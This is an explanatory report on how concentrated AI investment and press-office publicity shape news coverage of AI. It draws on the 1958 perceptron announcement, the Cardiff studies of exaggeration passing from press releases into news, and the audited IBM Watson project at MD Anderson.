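# How concentrated funding and public relations shape public discussion of AI, and what this does to universities

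## How AI news is made and how influence on it can be measured

Most people learn about AI from the news, quoted experts, advertising and politicians, and seldom from the research itself. Much of this material comes from organisations with a stake in how the public sees AI, including the companies that sell it, the universities and laboratories that study it, and the governments and donors that fund the work. Scholars of journalism, politics and science have long studied how such organisations affect what the public hears, and some now apply the same methods to AI. This influence is hard to isolate, since a reporter may repeat a company's claim because it came in a convenient form, because it is true, or for both reasons.

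A handful of companies have the most at stake. Writers use "Big Tech" for the largest technology companies, though they draw the list differently. According to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026), Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion by the end of October 2026 to future spending on data centres, leases, equipment and energy. Alphabet alone accounted for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year before, and Meta for over $800 billion. Total private investment in AI in 2022 was about $93.5 billion, 18 times the 2013 level, according to *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024). The two totals measure different things. Bloomberg's includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to data centres, and the companies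 report their commitments in different ways. These commitments are not publicity budgets, but companies that have signed for so much need investors, customers and governments to keep believing that AI will pay off, and they have the money to make that case.

### From announcement to story

When a company, university or scientific journal wants news coverage, its press office usually writes a press release, a page or two with a headline, a plain summary and a few quotations that reporters can use. Universities routinely involve the researchers in the drafting, while journals do so less consistently, according to *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016). The press office then sends the release to reporters or posts it on a service such as EurekAlert, which collects science releases.

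Many press releases go out under embargo, which means reporters get the material early if they agree not to publish before a set time. This gives them time to read the research and call people about it, and lets the press office choose when many outlets run the same story. News agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press write their own versions, which subscribing newspapers and websites can run with few changes. One agency reporter's interpretation of a release may therefore appear in dozens of outlets.

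A careful reporter also looks for an expert to quote, someone outside the project who can judge the claim. The choice matters because the expert may be a critic, a colleague suggested by the press office, or a professor whose laboratory takes money from the company. Reporters can address that last problem through disclosure, which means stating the tie or payment where readers will see it. AI companies can also address the public directly through keynote talks, blog posts and social media threads, which journalists then cover.

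In 1982 the communication scholar Oscar Gandy gave the name "information subsidy" to ready-made material, such as a press release or a briefing, that makes a story cheaper for a journalist to produce. Sumner and colleagues link the subsidy's importance to the finances of news, because science journalists with fewer staff and more copy to write routinely take content from releases, often without enough checking of their own. *Source Credibility as ‘Information Subsidy’* (2016) extends Gandy's idea beyond companies to Mexican human rights groups, which build a reputation for reliability with journalists and so shorten the time a reporter needs to verify what they send. A university's name can likewise shorten the time a reporter spends verifying a claim about AI. Using an information subsidy is not evidence of deceit, since accurate material also saves a reporter time.

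### Framing, agenda-setting and capture

Framing means presenting a subject so that some aspects stand out more than others. *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces the definition by the political communication scholar Robert Entman, in which a writer who frames an issue promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. For instance, two accurate articles can frame the same new data centre differently, one as an investment that brings construction jobs and the other as a burden on the local electricity supply.

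Agenda-setting is the influence of news on which subjects people think matter. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in the 1960s that the press was often poor at telling people what to think but "stunningly successful" at telling them what to think about. Heavy coverage of human extinction or job losses from AI, for example, could raise public concern about that subject without leading people to support a particular policy.

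Corporate capture is the claim that an institution meant to be independent has come to serve the companies that fund it. The phrase adapts the older idea of regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains the mechanism, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson. A small industry group with a lot to gain can organise and spend, whereas each member of a large public has too little at stake to act, so regulation drifts towards what the industry prefers. The paper also cites an argument that AI is especially open to capture because the technology changes fast, the companies know more about it than regulators do, and resources are concentrated. The analogy with universities and newsrooms is imperfect. A regulator has a legal duty to the public and makes formal decisions that anyone can compare with what the industry asked for, while a university makes thousands of small choices about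 research topics and hiring that few outsiders see.

### The perceptron announcement of 1958

The perceptron was a design for a machine that would learn to sort images from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. It is an ancestor of the neural networks behind today's AI. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt started the project at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, and the US Office of Naval Research began funding it in July 1957.

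A year later the Navy office presented the project to the press in Washington. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reconstructs the episode from documents and interviews. Rosenblatt and Marshall Yovits, the official responsible for the grant, both took part. No perceptron existed yet, so Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulation on an IBM 704, a $2 million computer that belonged to the Weather Bureau. The researchers showed it 100 squares, each on the left or the right of a field, and it identified the correct side 97 times.

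The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected Rosenblatt's perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A second *Times* report, headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", carried Rosenblatt's forecast that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. He said instant translation of speech was one more step away, though a difficult one. *The New Yorker* described the machine as the first serious rival to the human brain.

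The demonstration relied on simple arithmetic. An output unit in a perceptron adds up the signals that reach it, each multiplied by a weight, and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. In symbols, the output is 1 when Σ vᵢwᵢ ≥ θ and 0 otherwise, where vᵢ is the signal on line i, wᵢ is the weight of that line and θ is the threshold. Training changes the weights. Squares on the left stimulate different points of the machine's field of view from squares on the right, so a weighted sum can separate the two groups. Olazaran notes that the machine classified images by how much they overlapped, not by their geometry, and that it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if the researchers had placed both at random on the left or right.

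In the summer 1958 issue of the laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) predicted from theory that a small perceptron trained on 100 squares and 100 circles would classify a new square or circle correctly with a probability of 0.85, and added that simulations had confirmed the theory's main predictions. This is hard to reconcile with Olazaran's less optimistic account, which had the benefit of three more decades of work on such machines.

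Rosenblatt later blamed reporters for the excitement and compared them to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". That complaint can be partly checked against the magazine article, which he wrote himself. He opened by announcing a machine that would perceive its surroundings "without any human training or control". He wrote that a perceptron could in principle read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands, and that automatic translation lay one stage beyond. But his list of applications does not include a machine that reproduces itself or is conscious, and near the end he warned that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future." The article does not show whether the talk of consciousness came from the Navy's press material, an official's remarks in the room or the reporter.

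The Navy office had its own reason to want coverage. Yovits told Olazaran that a government body must issue press releases to keep public support, and that "if you do something good, you should publicise it". Rosenblatt's critics had interests too. The AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured a rival approach, described the perceptron's limits in a 1969 book. Papert later acknowledged that they were motivated partly by seeing money and effort go to work they considered misleading. Their mathematics could be right whatever their motives were, and so could Rosenblatt's work.

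The laboratory did build the machine, which had 400 light sensors and filled a room. It held a press demonstration on 23 June 1960, according to SNAC's archive entry *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*.

### Hype that comes true

For a study of influence, a suitable definition of hype is a claim that goes beyond the evidence available when someone makes it, whether or not it later proves true. The forecasts of 1958 fit this definition because the public heard about face recognition and instant translation when Rosenblatt had only a theory and some simulations with simple shapes. Computers now do recognise faces, read handwriting and translate speech, using neural networks that learn from examples, as Rosenblatt proposed.

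That success doesn't mean the evidence existed at the time. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes the advances that had to come first. In the mid-1960s the perceptron still classed George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman because of his hair. A team at Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits for the US Postal Service in the late 1980s, and further progress had to wait for the computer games industry's graphics chips and the vast stores of text and images on the internet. Nobody in Washington in 1958 could have cited any of this as evidence. Rosenblatt had chosen a good line of research but badly misjudged how long it would take, writing in 1958 that the next stage might take "two years or ten years".

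Other definitions handle the case differently. The philosopher Adriana Placani, whom *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) follows, treats hype as misrepresentation and overinflation of what AI can do, which makes a bold forecast that comes true hard to classify. Thais comes closer to the definition used here and counts as hype any claim about a system's performance or abilities that lacks rigorous support from experiment or theory. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) focuses on promises about the future, which sometimes precede breakthroughs but often do not, and adds that the power to create and spread them is unevenly distributed. *Hype or not?* (2025), a study of biomedical writing, uses the term more narrowly and looks for promotional words such as "innovative" and "promising". An announcement can use many such words without exaggerating any findings. The study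 treats exaggerated findings separately, for example when a paper reports that something might cause cancer and a news story drops the "might".

The date of the evidence matters for sceptics as well. In 2024 Thais listed claims that language models can reason among the unsupported claims of the day. Progress since then has made that judgement outdated as a description of what AI can do. Whether the claims were hype, however, depends on whether the people who made them had good evidence at the time.

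### Four kinds of evidence

To find out whether money or publicity shaped AI news, researchers mostly count sources, compare press releases with articles, examine funding records, and run experiments on readers.

Counting sources is the simplest method. The researcher collects a set of articles, notes whom the reporters quote or cite, and calculates each sector's source share, the proportion of those people or organisations that come from, say, industry or universities. The Reuters Institute at Oxford published an influential count of this general kind for British AI coverage in 2018. Counts can reveal patterns that are not visible in any single article. But a high industry share may only reflect that companies build the products and have the information about them, and a company's denial quoted in a hostile story counts as much as its reprinted boasts. Counts also miss sentences that reporters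 copy from a press release without attribution. The result also depends on how the researcher classifies people, since coding Rosenblatt only as a university scientist, for example, would hide the Navy's involvement in his work.

Comparing documents gives more direct evidence of how a claim reached the news. A researcher compares the research paper, press release and news article to find where a claim grew stronger or a caveat disappeared. Sumner and colleagues, from a group based at Cardiff University, have done this for health research, and they acknowledge two limits. They observed existing texts and did not assign releases to journalists at random, so a match between release and article is only a correlation. They also used the paper as their baseline, so they could not detect exaggeration in the paper itself. The second limit is serious in AI, where a company may write the paper, run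 the tests and issue the release, and where sometimes there is no paper.

Records of funding and industry ties include grants, contracts, tax filings, lobbying reports, co-author lists and the disclosures researchers attach to their work. An industry tie is any funding, employment, co-authorship or advisory post that links a researcher to a company. These records can show who paid whom, and sometimes when, but they rarely show that the payment changed anyone's mind. Funders pick people whose work they already like, so a scientist who takes company money and speaks well of the company may have already held that opinion. To make a case for corporate capture, a researcher would need to know how the institution behaved before it received the money, or how similar institutions behave without it. The records are also incomplete because the law requires disclosure of only some payments, so a missing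 entry is weak evidence that no money changed hands.

Experiments on readers and viewers test cause and effect more directly. Research on agenda-setting showed why they were needed. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw found in 1972 that the problems voters considered most important were those the media covered most, but editors might have been following their audience's concerns. A decade later, *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* tested whether coverage changes viewers' priorities, using volunteers who watched newscasts that the researchers had altered to give some problems more time. Researchers can do the same with AI stories by showing randomly assigned groups different versions of an article and comparing their answers to the same questions afterwards. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

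That control also makes experiments unlike everyday news reading. Participants read what the researcher gives them, often once and more attentively than they would on a phone, without the rival stories, jokes and arguments that surround real news. An experiment can show that a certain frame can shift opinion, but not who put that frame into the news, how many people saw it there, or whether it lasted beyond the following week.

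## How exaggeration passes from press releases into news

Many people who work on AI blame journalists for the hype around it. Zachary Lipton, then an assistant professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, called media coverage of AI "sensationalised crap" in the *Guardian*, and the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that many computer scientists make similar complaints in private. To test the complaint, researchers have to find out whether a claim first went beyond its evidence in the research paper, the press release or the news story. They have done this most thoroughly for health news, where there is usually a journal paper to compare the story with.

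### The 2014 Cardiff study

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) covers the 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 about published research relevant to human health. It also covers the journal paper behind each release and 668 print and online news stories about the research, but not radio or television.

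Coders compared each paper with its press release and the news stories about it. They looked for advice to readers that was more direct than the paper's, causal claims drawn from correlations, and claims about people drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations. They rated causal claims on a seven-step scale, where "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is low, "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" is higher, and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" is at the top. They rated the paper by its abstract and discussion, and the release and stories by their headlines and first two sentences. If a release or story ranked higher than the paper, they counted it as exaggerated.

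Among the releases to which each test applied, 40% exaggerated advice, 33% exaggerated a causal claim and 36% exaggerated what the work meant for humans. The news stories tended to match their releases:

- When a release exaggerated advice, 58% of the resulting stories did the same, compared with 17% when it did not.
- For causal claims the rates were 81% and 18%.
- For claims about humans they were 86% and 10%.

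The paper also expresses these gaps as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. For causal claims the sum goes like this:

- Odds of an exaggerated story after an exaggerated release: 0.81 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 4.26
- Odds of an exaggerated story after any other release: 0.18 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.22
- Odds ratio: 4.26 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 19.4

The published odds ratio is 19.7, and the small gap comes from rounding. An exaggerated story was about four and a half times as likely when the release was exaggerated (81 ÷ 18), not 20 times. The odds ratio is much larger because odds rise steeply as a rate approaches 100%. It is also imprecise (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 51.4) because only 34 releases with exaggerated causal claims received any coverage.

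The same rates give a rough idea of how much exaggeration journalists added themselves. In the causal analysis, 92 stories came from exaggerated releases, and 81% of these, about 75, were exaggerated. Another 169 stories came from other releases, and 18% of these, about 30, were exaggerated. So roughly seven in ten exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release. Journalists may have added the exaggeration in the rest, although some could have been working from a separate release issued by the journal.

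University press releases normally need the scientists' approval, and in the team's preliminary survey a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own releases were exaggerated. The team therefore holds scientists, rather than press officers, mostly responsible, and attributes the underlying problem to competition between universities and time pressure on reporters.

Some of the link between exaggeration in press releases and in news could still be coincidence. A reporter who never saw the release for a study on wine and cancer might write the same causal headline as the press officer. Sumner and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain much, because the quotations and study details in the stories also suggested that reporters had drawn on the releases.

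### Replications and the question of coverage

The Cardiff group repeated the exercise with a sample of 348 releases from the same 20 universities, issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015 (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*). This time, two people coded every item. The table gives the share of stories that exaggerated, first where the release had exaggerated and then where it had not.

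| Type of exaggeration | 2011 releases | Odds ratio | 2014–15 releases | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% against 17% | 6.5 | 49% against 60% | 0.7 |
| Causal claims | 81% against 18% | 19.7 | 82% against 16% | 23.7 |
| Claims about humans | 86% against 10% | 56.1 | 72% against 9% | 26.5 |

The results for causal claims and claims about humans held up, but the result for advice did not. Bratton and colleagues suspect their definition of exaggerated advice was the reason. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press officer added a sensible warning not to eat too much, the coders had to count the warning as exaggeration because it was not in the paper.

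A Dutch team unconnected with Cardiff examined 129 press releases from Dutch universities and 185 news articles. Leiden University's *Exaggeration in medical news starts with the press release* (2018) reports that when a release contained an exaggeration, 92% of articles repeated it, compared with 6% that exaggerated when the release had not.

The obvious motive for exaggerating is to get more coverage, but the evidence that it does so is less settled. In the 2014 study, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims received at least one story, against 50% of the others. The gaps for advice and for claims about humans were also seven points, and none of the three was statistically significant. The replication also found gaps in favour of exaggeration, of between one and 12 points, but these were not significant either. In an earlier Cardiff study of releases from scientific journals, Sumner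 and colleagues found more coverage for exaggerated causal claims (66% against 49%) but less for exaggerated advice (34% against 53%).

The Dutch study, *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("Exaggerated health news"; Schat, Bossema and colleagues, 2018), did find an advantage for exaggeration. It estimated that an exaggerated release was 1.45 times as likely to receive coverage, with a confidence interval from 1.02, which is almost no effect, to 2.04. Together, the studies rule out a large advantage for exaggeration in British health news, but not a small one. Bratton and colleagues also describe an experiment in which trainee journalists chose between releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither seemed to affect their choices, which they most often explained by the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

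### Changing the wording of releases

Comparing existing texts could not show whether press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, so the Cardiff group ran a randomised trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). Nine British press offices at journals, universities and funders sent the researchers their health releases before publication, and 312 releases were randomly assigned to four groups. For one group, the researchers suggested headlines and main claims that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation. For another, they suggested an explicit statement of whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got only a trivial word change, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press officers could accept or reject the suggestions. The team then coded 2,257 news items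 without knowing which group the related release was in.

The randomised comparison showed a small effect. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had suggested better-matched claims and in 52% when they had not. The gain came entirely from releases that received both suggestions, where 62% of headlines matched. When releases received only the suggestion about claims, 49% matched, compared with 52% in the control group. The share of stories whose main claims matched the evidence rose from 60% to 62%, which was not statistically significant.

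One reason for the weak result is that press officers had already become more cautious before the trial. Among releases on observational studies, 91% made suitably cautious main claims where the researchers had intervened, compared with 82% where they had not. A difference this small between the releases could produce only a small difference between the news stories.

Adams and colleagues also compared stories by what the final release contained, regardless of its assigned group, and found much wider gaps. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, against 32% otherwise. Stories mentioned whether the study could show cause and effect 20% of the time when the release did, against fewer than 1% otherwise. This comparison was not randomised, and careful press offices may differ from others in many ways. The trial is therefore modest evidence that the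 wording of releases affects the wording of news. It is better evidence that cautious claims don't reduce coverage, because 55% of releases were covered both with and without the suggested change to their claims.

Press offices may have become more careful in response to the 2014 paper. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020), the Cardiff group found causal overstatements in 28% of relevant releases in the first half of 2014 and 13% in the first half of 2015, after that paper came out. However, the 2011 rate was about 19%, so the 2014 rate may have been unusually high. Overstatement in news stories fell from 30% to 20%, but the sample was too small to distinguish this change from chance. A similar drop would be expected from the earlier findings. If about 70% of overstated releases and 15% of other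 releases lead to overstated stories, the fall in releases from 28% to 13% should reduce the rate in news only from about 30% to 22%.

### Did university influence grow in Switzerland?

None of this shows whether journalists have come to depend more on press offices over time. Scholars had long suspected that they had, because universities were hiring press officers while newspapers were cutting science reporters. Vogler and Schäfer (2020), in *Growing Influence of University PR on Science News Coverage*, tested this at the University of Zurich, the largest in Switzerland. For the years 2003 to 2017, they collected 5,378 university releases and website news items, and 13,985 articles that mentioned the university in four Zurich-based newspapers.

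Vogler and Schäfer used the kind of software that detects plagiarism. It cut each text into overlapping three-word sequences and compared every article with every release from the same year. It measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of sequences two texts share divided by the total number of different sequences in the two texts. Scores range from 0 for texts with no sequences in common to 1 for identical texts. Vogler and Schäfer treated an article as release-based if it scored above 0.009, and checked this low threshold by hand. In their samples, the matches were genuine for all of the highest-scoring pairs, 81% of pairs in the middle band and 5% of pairs below the threshold.

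On this measure 2,296 articles, about 16% of the total, drew on a release. The figures only weakly support Vogler and Schäfer's conclusion that the university's influence grew. They measured influence as release-based articles as a share of everything the four newspapers published, and that share had a weak upward trend (r = 0.24, p = 0.39) of a size that would often appear by chance in 15 yearly figures. The share of the newspapers' articles that mentioned the university grew steadily and strongly (r = 0.85). The fitted trend lines imply that release-based articles fell from about 19% of articles mentioning the university in 2003 to about 14% in 2017. The number of stories per release also fell, though this result just missed the usual threshold for significance.

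The university thus became more visible, without clear evidence that its press office gained influence over what newspapers wrote. The method would miss a reporter who rewrote a release in fresh words or phoned a scientist the press office had suggested, so that influence could have grown undetected. The evidence is also narrow, covering one university and four newspapers, all based in the same city. The finding on tone is clearer. Release-based articles had about three times the odds of being positive about the university. That could be the effect of the releases, or it could be because universities issue releases about good news.

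### Are journalists the main source of hype?

These studies suggest that exaggeration in health news often begins before the press release, in the paper itself. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, published in 2012, followed 41 medical trials from paper to press and looked for "spin", or wording that played up the positive findings. Spin appeared in 41% of the papers' abstracts, 46% of the releases and 51% of the news reports. Releases contained spin for 16 of the 17 trials whose abstracts had it, and for three of the 24 whose abstracts did not. The Cardiff group's 2020 paper similarly found that about 40% of the correlational studies it examined made causal claims in the journal article itself. Because the group counted as exaggeration only claims that went beyond the journal article, its figures understate how much of the problem started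 with researchers.

Studies that use software to compare far more texts suggest that journalists often tone claims down. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) found that news stories describe a finding with less certainty than the paper's abstract does. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) found the same for abstracts across 1.1 million pairs of matching statements, but journalists tended to overstate findings that researchers discuss in their limitations sections. These results are easier to reconcile with the Cardiff results because the software rated individual sentences from anywhere in a story, while the Cardiff coders concentrated on causal claims in headlines and opening lines.

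### What carries over to AI

These findings may extend to AI because a press release is an information subsidy in any field, and a reporter short of time has at least as much reason to reuse its wording for a neural network as for a drug trial. There is also some direct evidence. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. The overall tone was cautious, with more attention to current uses than to distant futures. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or vendors. Like the health research, this suggests that much of the enthusiasm comes from sources, although some of these articles may be short product stories that no critic would have bothered to comment on. The study period ended during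 a lull in coverage, months before ChatGPT appeared, so the results may not apply to the much heavier reporting since.

AI researchers also contribute to hype. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) judges that hype is probably worst in industry publicity and the media but still common in research papers. It gives the example of a 2018 paper that claimed machine translation had reached human parity when, by common-sense standards, it had not. The 2021 paper is mainly concerned with the opposite error, in which researchers exaggerate the failures of AI systems. The Cardiff scale would miss that error because it measured only claims that were too strong.

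Promotional language in research papers has become much more common. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "novel", "innovative", "robust" and "outstanding", appeared in the abstracts of 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024. Use of these words, adjusted for the length of the abstract, rose in all 23 fields. Business papers had the highest rate for most of the period, but computer science papers recently overtook them.

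The rise in promotional language accelerated after 2022, when AI writing tools became widely available. Cunningham and colleagues compared abstracts in the four scientific fields they examined closely. The quarter with the most words typical of AI-generated text, such as "delve" and "underscores", used about 30% more promotional words than the quarter with the fewest. AI tools may be adding the promotional language, or authors who like such language may be more likely to use the tools.

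The count is a poor guide to exaggeration as the Cardiff group defined it, since "novel" can be a fair description of a new method. Some words on the list also have technical meanings in computer science, where an "efficient" algorithm is one that uses few resources. The field also includes much besides AI. However, the count does suggest that abstracts have become less neutral, so a press release that is faithful to the paper may still repeat promotional language.

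*The hype effect* reports an experiment on how exaggeration affects audiences. In it, 622 people in the United States each watched one of ten news videos about AI, chosen at random. The videos covered self-driving cars or finance, with neutral, low or high levels of hype and good or bad outcomes, and appeared to come from an unidentified source, an international broadcaster or a scientific institution. The amount of hype had little direct effect on how credible viewers found the scientists. Ratings of journalists and news sources depended more on viewers' existing attitudes to AI, their emotions and the source of the video. More anxious viewers rated everyone as less credible.

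This is some comfort to scientists who worry that exaggerated coverage will damage their reputations, but the study has limits. The researchers randomly assigned the videos but not the viewers' anxiety, so the link between anxiety and distrust is a correlation. Each of the ten videos had only about 62 viewers, which makes small effects hard to detect. The experiment also measured trust in the messengers, so viewers could have kept their trust in the scientists and still come away with an inflated idea of what AI can do. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports that a national panel of US adults between 2023 and 2025 rated AI scientists below both scientists in general and climate scientists, mainly because respondents thought AI was causing unintended consequences.

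The hardest part of the Cardiff method to apply to AI is its baseline, the paper against which claims are checked. An AI company may write its own paper or publish none, and a university may publicise a working paper that no journal has reviewed, as happened with an MIT paper on AI and ransomware in 2025. Even when the paper is sound, a press release or news story can turn a good score on a test set into a claim that the system can do a job, much as health stories turn results in mice into claims about people. A coder could mark that exaggeration if the paper avoided it. Without an independent paper, the only way to catch it may be to see how the system performs once customers use it.

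## IBM Watson and the MD Anderson Cancer Center, 2011–2022

Outsiders did eventually learn how IBM's heavily promoted Watson system performed. IBM and MD Anderson, one of the best-known cancer hospitals in the United States, presented it to the public in 2013. An official audit and two investigations by the medical news site STAT later documented what hospitals had received.

### From quiz show to hospital

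In February 2011 Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful contestants on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, on national television. The show's clues often rely on puns and allusions, so matching keywords is not enough to answer them. Watson identified what kind of answer a clue required, searched millions of pages of text stored in its memory and produced a long list of possible answers. It then scored each one on many kinds of evidence, such as whether the dates fitted. A formula that IBM's engineers had tuned on thousands of old clues with known answers combined these scores into an estimate of how likely each answer was to be correct. Watson pressed the buzzer only if the estimate for its best answer was high enough.

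Doctors also search large amounts of text for a few relevant facts, and medicine soon became the most popular suggestion for Watson's next use. Science-Based Medicine, a website that examines medical claims, cites headlines such as "The future of health care could be elementary with Watson". But for many cancer patients nobody knows which treatment is best, whereas a quiz clue has one right answer, which the producers know.

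Lynda Chin, who chaired the genomic medicine department at the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, told the university's auditors that she had approached IBM with the idea for the cancer project, according to their report, which The Medical Republic's *When it comes to medical care, the dreams of artificial intelligence* quotes at length. The hospital and IBM signed their first contract in June 2012, with an initial payment of $2.4 million. The contract covered a pilot system to analyse the hospital's own data, starting with lower-risk cases of myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder that can turn into leukaemia.

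Under the contract, the project was also to help both partners understand how its data might be used in a commercial cancer product that IBM had been developing with the health insurer WellPoint since September 2011.

### The announcement of October 2013

On 18 October 2013 the hospital and IBM announced the system, called the Oncology Expert Advisor. They wrote in the first sentence of the press release that MD Anderson was "using" Watson "for its mission to eradicate cancer" (MD Anderson, 2013). They said the program would read patients' records and the medical literature, suggest treatments, help doctors spot adverse reactions and match patients with clinical trials. Doctors would have "immediate, worldwide access to MD Anderson's expertise" through a computer or mobile device.

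Much of the release was hedged. It called the system a prototype and used the words "expected to" five times. Other passages were not hedged. Chin said that patients "will be automatically matched to appropriate clinical trials". The release also said Watson had a proven ability to extract insights from doctors' free-text notes, but cited no study. It gave no figure for how often the system's advice was right. Its only performance figures were for the computer, which was 240% better in "system performance" than in 2011 and needed 75% less hardware.

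The language about eradicating cancer came from MD Anderson (2012), which had used it a year earlier to launch its Moon Shots Program, a campaign against eight cancers that depended heavily on donors. The grander claims about Watson came mostly from IBM. Manoj Saxena, who ran the Watson business, said in the release that it represented "a new era of computing". At that day's news conference, he said that Watson "learns and grows like humans do" (The Texas Tribune, 2013). Outsiders cannot tell which press office wrote the unquoted parts of the joint release.

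MD Anderson went further when it addressed patients directly, writing in the blog post *The future of cancer treatment and research* that the system "will soon be used by our doctors and researchers".

### How the news carried the promise

The Associated Press reported that the hospital "has now employed" Watson in its war on cancer, although the same item called the system a prototype. The agency did not invent this claim, since the press release itself began in the present tense. The release said that the system was "expected to" help doctors develop treatment plans, but AIwire's trade report, *MD Anderson Teams up with Watson for “Moon Shots”* (2013), described physicians using it to do so. The Cardiff group measured this kind of strengthening in health news, though here there was no research paper to compare the claims with.

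Some reporters were more careful. Bio-IT World's *Alemtuzumab, My Dear Watson* (2013) joked about Watson's "new gig as a clinical advisor" but added that the hospital's cancer specialists had been working with it only tentatively, for about a year. The Texas Tribune described a demonstration that drew on 25,000 leukaemia cases and quoted its presenter, the MD Anderson doctor Courtney DiNardo, as stressing that clinicians would make the final decision. Still, both people the Tribune quoted about the system worked for the partners.

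For years, Watson continued to look like a nearly finished product. According to *MIT Technology Review*'s "A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions" (2017), IBM gave *Forbes* the impression in 2013 that Watson would be in use with patients within months. In 2015 the *Washington Post* wrote that Watson was "training alongside doctors to do what they can't". *MIT Technology Review* holds both IBM and MD Anderson responsible for the inflated expectations. IBM also addressed the public directly, in television commercials with celebrities such as Serena Williams and Bob Dylan.

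### The University of Texas audit

The University of Texas System's audit of the project became public in February 2017. The hospital had spent $62.1 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). About $39 million went to IBM, roughly 16 times the initial payment. Most of the rest went to the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which was to write a business plan for selling the system and help connect it to the hospital's databases. Reports of PwC's share range from $21 million to $23 million.

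The hospital had sought competitive bids for only one of the project's seven service agreements. The other six were worth $51.4 million, and CIO, a magazine for technology managers, reports that staff had not formally justified and approved two of them. The hospital extended IBM's contract 12 times. According to Ars Technica, some fees were set just below the level that required approval from the university's governing board. The auditors checked ten invoices and found evidence of proper review and approval for only two. The hospital had spent donations before they arrived, which left the project with a deficit of $11.59 million.

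Staff told the auditors they had understood that IBM was selected because Watson was proprietary. Publicity may have affected the spending, because a hospital that wants the system shown on television can buy it only from IBM. The auditors did not test that explanation.

In an audit extract published in The Cancer Letter's *Is it research or run-of-the-mill IT?* (2017), Chin defends the project as donor-funded research that was too risky for ordinary grants and not subject to the rules for hospital computer systems. The auditors disagreed, and she questioned their objectivity. The university's chancellor, William McRaven, accepted that contractors had been paid whether or not they completed the work originally agreed. He added that research goals had shifted so much that the original contracts were often moot, and that the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met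 the revised goals.

When IBM ended its support in September 2016, the system was not in clinical use, and no other hospital had piloted it. IBM's agreement with the university barred using the system on patients because the system was not ready. Yet *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (McCallion, 2017) reports that, after the audit came out, IBM told *Forbes* that the project had succeeded and that the hospital could probably have put the system into use if it had wanted to. This is hard to reconcile with the agreement, unless IBM meant that the hospital could have done so after much more work.

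IBM also said that the system's recommendations agreed with experts 90% of the time, according to the trade magazine MM+M. Hospital staff told the auditors that the system had reached nearly 90% accuracy in an internal test on lung cancer, and that it needed significant updating before anyone could test it further.

### What publicity does not explain

The project failed partly because the hospital replaced its patient record system, ClinicStation, with a commercial one called Epic in 2016, and nobody adapted the Oncology Expert Advisor to read the new records. Its information on drugs and clinical trials also went out of date. A system with less publicity would have faced the same problem. The auditors hinted that the hospital's own IT department, which Chin's team had bypassed, might have helped solve it.

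The hospital also kept expanding the project, adding five more types of leukaemia eight months after the start and lung cancer two years after that. The plan included pilots at two other hospitals, according to a *Forbes* account quoted by the consultancy Best Practice AI, but neither took place. The technology commentator Thomas Dinsmore, in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, notes that the university's board had approved the outside pilot phase in February 2014, two and a half years before IBM withdrew, and blames poor leadership.

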